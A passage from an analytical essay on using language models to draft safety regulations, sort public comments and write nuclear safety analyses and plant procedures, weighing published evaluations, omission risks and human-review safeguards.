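Anyone who compares a revised rule with the old text will notice a missing exception, but a new rule has no old text to compare. The reason for a limit and the assumption behind it are in the accident report, the preamble and the memories of experienced staff, not in the binding text, so comparing rules would not reveal their loss. Future regulators will look in the preamble for the reason, so a preamble of "word salad" would harm them even if the rule itself were sound. The same losses can occur in a single plant's documents, but a federal rule passes them on to every company it covers.

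Some assumptions behind safety rules do become outdated. Brake pedal requirements made sense when every car had a human driver, but in 2026 the department proposed dropping them for cars with higher levels of automated driving, as Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reports. Someone has to find every other provision that assumes a driver uses foot controls, and a language model could be very useful for this because a tired lawyer may miss one.

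### Sorting the objections

During public comment, a pilot, a pipeline welder or a rival company can point out what a draft has lost. According to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report, the Department of Transportation is using AI agents to categorise comments and detect their sentiment. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative tool to classify each commenter as supportive of, opposed to or neutral about a proposal.

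The sentiment of a public comment is a poor guide to the safety problems it raises. If a welder writes, "I support this rule, but the pressure limit is too high for pipes with old seams," a tool that correctly records this as support would still miss the safety objection. An agency must answer significant objections however few people raise them, so counting opinions is not enough.

Sorting comments into categories can also hide objections. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *CAFE-public-comments* is an exploratory prototype for sorting comments on fuel-economy rules. Its language model version gives each comment one label: legal, compliance, economics, technology, or other. It first checks whether the legal label applies and, if so, moves on to the next comment. There is no label for safety, so a comment that makes a legal argument and also warns about lighter cars in crashes would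 count only as legal. The developers write that the prototype is neither the department's current method nor a way to remove people from the process.

The risk grows if similar models draft the rule and analyse the comments on it. The tests on shared errors suggest that the comment tool could undervalue an objection for the same reason that the drafting model left out the constraint. The fifth prediction is a warning about such feedback, because it passes through a model very like the flawed controller. According to Public Citizen, an advocacy group, SweetREX could draft a proposal, analyse the comments on it and write the final rule, with human oversight at the agency's discretion.

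Agencies need help handling public comments. Skerry, in *Don't Believe the Hype*, reports that Southern California's air pollution authority rejected a proposed rule on gas appliances after receiving more than 20,000 AI-generated comments opposing it. Staff can't read that many comments carefully, but a model that groups near-identical letters could free them to read the unusual ones. Jones and Ünel, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, write that AI promises to make rulemaking more efficient, including the processing of masses of comments, but may make it less transparent. Filtering comments is still better than not taking them at all, and Bloomberg Law's *Trump Agencies Lean Into Shortcuts for Public Comment Process* (2025) reports that the administration has repeatedly skipped the comment stage.

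### Britain's published tests

Britain's transport ministry also uses Gemini on public comments, but it has published a detailed evaluation. Its Consultation Analysis Tool finds themes in the responses. Officials read a random sample and correct the list of themes before the tool applies it to every response. Horton (2026) reports in *DfT turns to AI to tackle consultation data overload* that the ministry has used the tool for a national transport strategy and for rules on booking driving tests, and that policy experts make the final decisions.

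The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) used blind tests, in which people and the tool worked separately, and live pilots, in which people corrected the tool's output. The second row below uses the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the tool misses a theme in a response or adds a wrong one.

| Measure | Blind tests | Live pilots |
|---|---|---|
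| Share of the human list of themes that the tool found | 75% | 90% |
| F1 score for matching themes to responses | 0.75 | 0.93 |

Google advertises the tool as up to 90% accurate. In the blind results, which better show what the tool misses by itself, it missed a quarter of the themes that people found. Part of the difference between the two tests may arise because reviewers tend to accept an answer they have already seen, but the tests used different questions, so the size of this effect is unknown. People also disagree about themes, and where the ministry could compare, the tool generally agreed with people at least as well as they agreed with one another.

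The ministry's sampling suits its purpose of finding the main themes. If 2% of responses mention a theme, a random sample of 149 has a 95% chance of including at least one that does. But if only one engineer among 10,000 respondents has noticed a dangerous omission, the sample has a 1.5% chance of including that response. The tool also searches for rare themes, called "golden insights", and it processes every response, whereas human analysts sometimes read only a sample. For a safety rule, the accuracy of that search would matter more than either row of the table.

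### Do people catch what a fluent draft leaves out?

The best argument for AI drafting is that delays in rulemaking also cause deaths. Suppose a new rule would prevent 10 deaths a year, and a model cuts the drafting time from 12 months to one. Even if the AI draft omits a condition and the resulting rule prevents only nine deaths a year, it will have prevented about eight before the slower draft could take effect. The more complete rule would then need about eight years to catch up, and someone may well have corrected the omission by then.

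The calculation reverses when the model drafts a repeal. If an agency wrongly concludes that a rule preventing 10 deaths a year is obsolete, removing it 11 months sooner leads to about nine more deaths. The department has announced that it will probably revisit existing rules to reduce administrative burdens (Federal Register, 2025), and a leaked presentation from the Department of Government Efficiency included a proposal to use AI to eliminate half of all federal regulations. The argument from lives saved applies to new protections, but much of the current enthusiasm is for removing old rules, many of which may deserve repeal.

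Defenders add that people still review and sign every rule. The closest large-scale evidence on such review comes from another British tool for analysing comments. For the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people checked how the tool had assigned themes to responses about disability benefits. They spent a median of 19 seconds on each response, taking longer over long ones, and left 73% of the assignments unchanged. When one reviewer checked each response, the reviewers added 19,047 missing themes and removed 6,498 incorrect ones.

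That is encouraging about the reviewers, but their task was easy because most responses were short and appeared on the screen beside the themes. An official reviewing a draft rule has to notice that it lacks an exception which may appear only in a 50-year-old accident report. Ascher suggests that agencies avoid models wherever checking the output takes as much work as doing the analysis. A lawyer can easily check whether a rule fits one court decision, but would struggle to check a claim that it fits all relevant precedent. By this test, an agency could safely use a model to tidy a preamble's prose, but not to establish that a draft preserves every lesson from past accidents, because that claim would be nearly impossible to check.

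Review time is also limited. If a proper check takes 40 hours and a draft takes 20 minutes, Gemini can produce 120 drafts while one lawyer checks the first. Ascher therefore wants the number of drafts to depend on how many people can review them. A department that is "flooding the zone" while employing fewer lawyers is doing the opposite. White House reviewers and the public also check the rules, but their time is limited too, and an airline's lawyers are more likely to notice a costly requirement than a missing one.

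The department could measure how much its reviewers miss. Ascher proposes running models on the comments from past rulemakings and comparing their summaries with the agency's own. A similar test could work for drafts. Staff could give Gemini the evidence behind a rule that experts have written but not yet published, remove two or three conditions from its draft, and ask reviewers who don't know about the changes to approve it. The rule would have to be unpublished because Gemini could reproduce a published rule's exceptions from its training without working out why they were needed. The sterile cockpit rule, for example, probably appears many times in Gemini's training data.

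## Language models drafting procedures and safety analyses for hazardous plants

Safety regulations mostly reach workers through their employers' documents, such as an airline's manuals or a chemical plant's operating procedures. Language models can draft these documents and the safety analyses that regulators read before they allow a plant to run. In the United States, government laboratories and software companies are testing this for nuclear reactors. These documents are long, repetitive and full of cross-references, which suits language models, but an omission can make a draft dangerous even if every line in it is correct.

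### A batch procedure with one step missing

An operating procedure is a control action that its author issues once and operators carry out many times. It specifies what they do, in what order and within what limits, and it can stay in force long after its author has left the company. A supervisor who gives a bad order in person may see that operators are confused and withdraw it, but the author of a procedure is rarely present when operators follow it.

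Consider a constructed example, in which operators make a chemical by adding a reagent to warm solvent. The reaction gives off heat. The correct procedure has four steps:

1. Fill the vessel with solvent and heat it to 60°C.
2. Start the stirrer and check that it is turning.
3. Add the reagent evenly over four hours, keeping the temperature below 70°C.
4. After two hours, set the stirrer to full speed and take a sample.

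With the stirrer on, the reagent reacts as it arrives and the cooling system removes the heat. Suppose a new draft omits step 2. An operator who follows it adds the reagent to still liquid, where it sinks and hardly reacts. The procedure requires the operator to monitor only the temperature, which stays safely below 70°C. After two hours, half of the reagent is lying at the bottom, and the operator sets the stirrer to full speed as instructed. If the whole charge would heat the mixture by 120°C without cooling, half of it can heat the mixture by up to 60°C almost at once, taking it to 120°C, which is above the solvent's boiling point of 110°C.

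A reviewer who checked each line of this draft against the plant's data would find no error. An experienced operator would probably start the stirrer anyway, so the procedure might work for years and then fail when a new operator followed it exactly as written.

### Idaho's work with Microsoft

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses commercial reactors in the United States, and the Department of Energy (DOE) authorises experimental reactors at its own sites. Both require a safety analysis, which describes the plant, what could go wrong and how the design and the operators will prevent it. An error in a limit can pass from the analysis into the plant's tests and procedures.

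These documents are expensive. *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026) reports a cost of $500 million and a duration of seven years for NuScale, a small reactor design. The targets are $10 million and a year and a half, the latter set by a presidential order.

In July 2025, Idaho National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would use a Microsoft tool to generate engineering and safety reports. The laboratory justifies this by saying that developers spend much of their time compiling data and wording from existing documents. The tool would compile this material but not analyze it, and people would verify the result.

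*Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026) tested the tool on one chapter of a safety analysis. The chapter described a real test facility at the laboratory with a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor inside it. The facility can host reactors that produce up to 20 megawatts of heat. An orchestrator coordinated agents that retrieved source passages, wrote the text and reviewed it. They all used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, because the government's secure cloud did not yet offer a newer one.

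The facility's design documents limit leakage from the containment building to 5,500 cubic centimetres a second at the test pressure. The tool's draft gave 10,500. A building that leaked 8,000 in a test would pass under the draft, despite exceeding the real limit by 45%. Nuclear safety analysts who reviewed the chapter also found that it gave a reactor power of 600 megawatts, 30 times the maximum the facility can host. The draft described boric acid control and emergency core cooling, which belong to other kinds of reactor. It also lacked some facility-specific information and included parts of the agents' conversations with one another.

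The researchers also gave one section of the chapter to two newer chatbots and scored all three drafts from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent):

| | Microsoft tool (GPT-4o) | ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Technical semantics | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Completeness | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Traceability to sources | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Newer models evidently do much better, and models have improved again since this test. But ChatGPT got full marks for factual correctness although its draft never mentioned the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency, because such a score covers only what a draft contains. One perfect section also does not establish that a model is reliable over a whole application. If reviewers check 50 facts and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 6%. Even a 1% error rate would leave about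 20 errors in a document containing 2,000 facts.

Nobody could count the omissions systematically, because the facility's approved safety analysis followed an older template and was of little use for comparison.

### How a fact gets lost before the model writes anything

The tool splits the source documents into chunks, searches for chunks that match the section it is writing, and passes them to the model. Sinha Roy and colleagues varied the search settings one at a time. When they allowed loosely matching chunks, the draft included plausible features that the documents did not clearly support, such as a secondary control centre. When they accepted only the closest matches, the draft omitted the wind and snow loads. When neighbouring chunks shared no text, the draft described the reactor building thoroughly but did not reliably cover the cooling systems.

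The search software also could not read tables or images, which contained many of the parameters. If the stirrer check in the batch example had been a note on an engineering drawing, the model would not have received it, and telling it to be thorough would not have helped. These results come from the researchers' own reading of very few drafts, so they are better evidence that search settings matter than of which settings are best.

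The analysts estimated that the draft would save about 50% of the time needed to write the document, but they did not time anyone finishing it. NRIC's *Evaluation of AI Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (2026), which sets out the laboratory's plan for the test, had already named savings of up to 50% as the potential benefit. The estimate may be right, but it would be more convincing if some analysts had corrected the draft, others had written the chapter from scratch, and a third group had checked both for errors.

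### A licence application in a day

In March 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) announced a larger demonstration with the software company Everstar. Everstar's tool, Gordian, converted a safety analysis in the DOE's format into part of an NRC licence application. It generated 208 pages in one day, which would typically take a team of people four to six weeks.

Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) reports that an expert found the tool's draft about as good as a first draft by human authors. Experts had written instructions that made the tool cite a source for its statements and check its own work. The tool also identified missing and inconsistent information in the source documents, which is an advantage because human reviewers can overlook such problems for several rounds.

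However, Gordian had some trouble telling a parameter's safety limit from its normal operating range. In the batch example, operators should stay below 70°C, and the solvent boils at 110°C. A draft that confused the two could let operators run the vessel at 105°C, believing it was safe. Both numbers would be genuine and have a source, so checking the citations could easily miss the mistake.

Other projects are at earlier stages. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2026) has studied whether AI could draft safety reports for transporting very small reactors. Slides on the NRC's website list pilots, including a licence renewal for Idaho State University's reactor.

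### Is writing the analysis itself a safeguard?

The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, argues in *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) that such projects mistake the purpose of licensing. It says the documents are meant to ensure that the people responsible for a reactor's risks understand and control them. To write the section on leakage, an engineer has to find the limit, ask where it came from and notice if it conflicts with the ventilation design. The engineer may do none of this when approving a finished paragraph. Britain's nuclear regulator explicitly requires operators to demonstrate that they understand their hazards.

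The institute also expects that reviewers will trust fluent text too readily. It cites a 2025 review by NASA researchers Mallory Graydon and Sarah Lehman, who found no substantiated evidence that language models can properly generate the arguments in a safety case. They warned that automation changes the human's role in a way that "might set the human up to fail".

Some of the institute's other evidence is weaker. The institute cites a test in which GPT-4o and a Claude model answered fewer than half of the factual questions correctly, but the questions tested what the models remembered, while licensing tools look facts up in the project's documents. The institute also predicts that a proper review would probably take longer than writing the documents without AI, which seems unlikely for Gordian's draft. At 20 minutes a page, one expert would need about 69 hours, or nearly nine working days,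 to check 208 pages, which is much less than a team's four to six weeks. The prediction is more plausible if the expert also has to look for omissions.

The argument about understanding is harder to answer, but it applies much more to some tasks than to others. Engineers learn a great deal from working out what happens if the stirrer is off, but little from copying a finished analysis from one agency's format into another's. Idaho's original description of its tool was consistent with this distinction because it excluded analysis. Such tools may already be starting to do analysis, since the DOE describes Gordian as equipped with physics and engineering tools so that its output is "computed and verified, not inferred".

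The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* calls for a federal ban on generative AI in this work. A ban would protect the analysis, but it would also stop engineers from using a model to find contradictions among hundreds of documents.

### The regulator's position

In an October 2024 report, the NRC concluded that its regulations and the more than 500 guides it reviewed could generally accommodate AI, though more guidance might help in some areas. Its web page on preparing for AI, last updated in November 2026, now calls AI "super intelligence" and mentions no separate rule for applications drafted by AI. The DOE's team wants a formal NRC working group on the subject.

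In practice, the applicant is responsible for every sentence, whether a person or a language model wrote it. The NRC kept this principle in a rule it completed in October 2026. According to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), companies may use analyses and test data from government demonstration reactors in commercial applications, but they must show that they meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety.

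The rule covers almost exactly the conversion that Gordian performed, although it isn't about AI. The duty to identify differences is the hardest part to automate. A model can accurately convert every statement about the demonstration reactor without checking whether the commercial site floods. The AI Now Institute adds that, under an agreement between the two agencies, the NRC's reviews of reactors the DOE has approved will concentrate on new risks. An old error in the DOE's document might therefore get little attention in the NRC's review.

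The nuclear regulator, the NRC, also uses language models. *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (Graham, 2026) reports an account by Basia Sall, the NRC's chief data officer. In one example on NRC slides, the prompt asks a model to take an application to raise a reactor's power, sort its sections into three bins, and explain each choice. Under this kind of graded approach, more important sections get closer review, so a section that the model put in the wrong bin could get less scrutiny.

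### Language models as hazard analysts

A company could also ask a language model to find the hazards. In an early case study published in 2023, Qi and colleagues used ChatGPT for STPA on an automatic emergency brake for cars and a system for managing electricity demand. They concluded that ChatGPT might be inadequate without human intervention but could outperform human experts if people designed the collaboration carefully. Today's models are far stronger, so they may be adequate for simple systems without human intervention.

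*Integrating STPA with Large Language Models* uses a household smoke alarm as its example. One of the hazards it lists resembles the missing stirrer check. After a short power cut, the alarm may indicate normal operation before anything has verified that it can still detect smoke. The paper reports no measurements, but it describes the main risk well as an "illusion of completeness", in which a long and fluent list of hazards looks like a finished analysis. It recommends using the model to suggest hazards, then testing each one against an explicit model of the system to check whether the component exists, whether the system can reach that state, and whether the action would violate a constraint.

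Testing suggestions this way removes false items but takes time. If a model suggests 300 hazards and an engineer spends ten minutes on each, the review takes 50 hours. The review also does not address hazards that the model left out. The paper therefore proposes that researchers compare models with experienced analysts on the share of known hazards they find, the number of false ones they list and the time experts need to check the list. A test that reported only how many of the suggestions were sensible would favour a model that listed obvious hazards.

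### Osprey and the approval of plans

A model can also write instructions for immediate use. *Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) describes software that plans and runs operations at scientific facilities. Staff use it in the control room of the Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator in California that supplies X-rays to more than 40 experimental stations.

An operator types a request in ordinary language. Osprey turns it into a defined task, selects the tools that the task needs and writes a complete plan before it uses any of them. People can then intervene at two points:

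- In planning mode, the operator sees the whole plan and can approve, edit or reject individual steps.
- Before an action with side effects, the software pauses and shows the operator the code or command that it is about to run. It saves its state, so the operator can take as long as necessary.

Steps that only read data can run without approval, but at the accelerator every step that controls the machine needs it. Fixed operating boundaries also block unauthorised changes. In one demonstration, an operator asked Osprey how the beam size changed as magnetic devices opened and closed. Osprey found the right controls among more than 10,000 channels, looked up the devices' past range of movement, wrote the measurement script and ran it, which would have taken an expert several hours.

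Such a plan has a shorter life than a plant procedure, so a missing precondition affects only one run, and the person who approves the plan is there to see the result. But one approval can cover many actions. The script moved a device through 30 positions and back, so an operator who approved it once would have approved around 60 movements. Even a correct script would contain no reminder to check whether those movements could disturb a research group's experiment in progress.

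The approval settings are configurable, and users can change some of them with a short typed command while the software is running. This is convenient for harmless work, but for anything else the facility needs to restrict who may relax the settings. Otherwise, a tired operator could switch off the reviews one by one. Hellert and colleagues show that the approval steps work technically, but they do not report how often operators rejected a plan or missed a fault in one, which would be the best evidence of how much protection the steps give.

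### One model writes the procedure and checks it

Suppose the model that omitted the stirrer check also writes the hazard analysis for the batch procedure. It goes through the draft step by step and lists ways each action could be unsafe, such as overfilling the vessel, overheating the solvent or adding the reagent too fast. These are all reasonable, but the draft has no step for starting the stirrer, so the analysis doesn't cover what happens if nobody starts it. Because the two documents agree, a manager will probably find them more convincing than the procedure alone.

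A different model can still miss the omission when it does the analysis, because both models work from the same incomplete text. If the same model drafts the procedure and analyzes it, it may also repeat its own misreading of the plant, as the tests of shared errors connected with Project Vend showed.

STPA can help find steps missing from a draft procedure because its analysts draw the control structure before they look for unsafe actions. They can list the actions by going through every motor, valve and heater in the plant that an operator can reach, and ask whether leaving each one off could be dangerous. That list would include the stirrer motor even if the procedure didn't mention it. This works only if someone builds the control structure from drawings and a walk through the plant, because a model that reconstructed it from the draft would omit the stirrer again.

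Nuclear licensing could develop the same circularity. The DOE plans a reviewing agent that will compare AI-generated documents with the NRC's guidance. This should catch missing sections and wrong formats, but if the guidance asks for a leak limit without specifying its value, a draft that gives 10,500 complies just as well as one that gives 5,500.

Changes to procedures at operating plants are a greater concern. Before a US nuclear plant changes a procedure, its staff must assess whether the change needs the NRC's approval. Idaho National Laboratory (2025) has studied whether language models could speed up this work by interpreting a plant's technical specifications. Bradley Fox, chief executive of the software company Nuclearn, asked in slides on the NRC's website whether the assessment could be "entirely automated". If one model both revised a procedure and judged whether the revision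 needed approval, the same error could affect both tasks and keep the change from reaching the NRC.

### Which safeguards catch which errors

The wrong leak limit and the missing stirrer check need different safeguards:

| Safeguard | Wrong leak limit | Missing stirrer check |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable sources | Good, if someone opens the source | Poor, because there is no sentence to trace |
| Recorded assumptions | Poor | Good, if the draft must state the condition of the equipment |
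| Independent analyst | Good, if the analyst uses the design documents | Good, if the analyst starts from the plant |
| Simulator trial | Poor | Good, if the simulation covers unstirred reagent |
| Operators' reports | Poor, unless someone knows the right value | Good, but possibly too late |

Traceable sources are the easiest of these to add. In Idaho's comparison, Claude cited the document and section for each piece of technical information, while ChatGPT only listed its documents at the end. With Claude's citations, a reviewer could check the leak limit in a minute. To find omissions, the reviewer has to check that every limit and warning in the source documents appears in the draft. Software could do most of this if it can read tables and drawings.

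Recording assumptions works best when the author must fill in fixed fields, such as the state of every motor and valve before the first step. A blank beside "stirrer" would prompt a reader to ask about its state. A language model may fill the blank with a plausible guess, so each entry needs a source or confirmation from someone who has checked the equipment.

An independent analyst guards against both errors but costs the most, though some of the savings from faster drafting could pay for one. The analyst should list the hazards before seeing the model's list, because people who have read a fluent answer tend to follow its reasoning.

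In a simulator trial, operators follow the draft literally while engineers vary the starting conditions. The trial can reveal only what the simulation includes. If the simulation assumes perfect mixing, the reagent will react normally even with the stirrer off, so the faulty procedure will pass.

Operators' reports are the only safeguard in the table that uses experience with the released procedure. According to the fifth prediction, this kind of channel is needed, but operators who quietly start the stirrer at the right time may see no reason to report anything. The company can ask them which steps they add or skip. It also needs an engineer with the authority to withdraw the procedure, and a rule that any correction reopens the hazard analysis, because the analysis probably has the same gap.

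All of these safeguards depend on people who know the plant well. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) warns that AI could erode the skills of nuclear operators, regulators and researchers. Engineers who have only corrected drafts may not notice what a draft leaves out. A company could preserve much of that knowledge by having its engineers write the hazard analysis themselves and using the model to assemble the application, check the numbers and search for contradictions.
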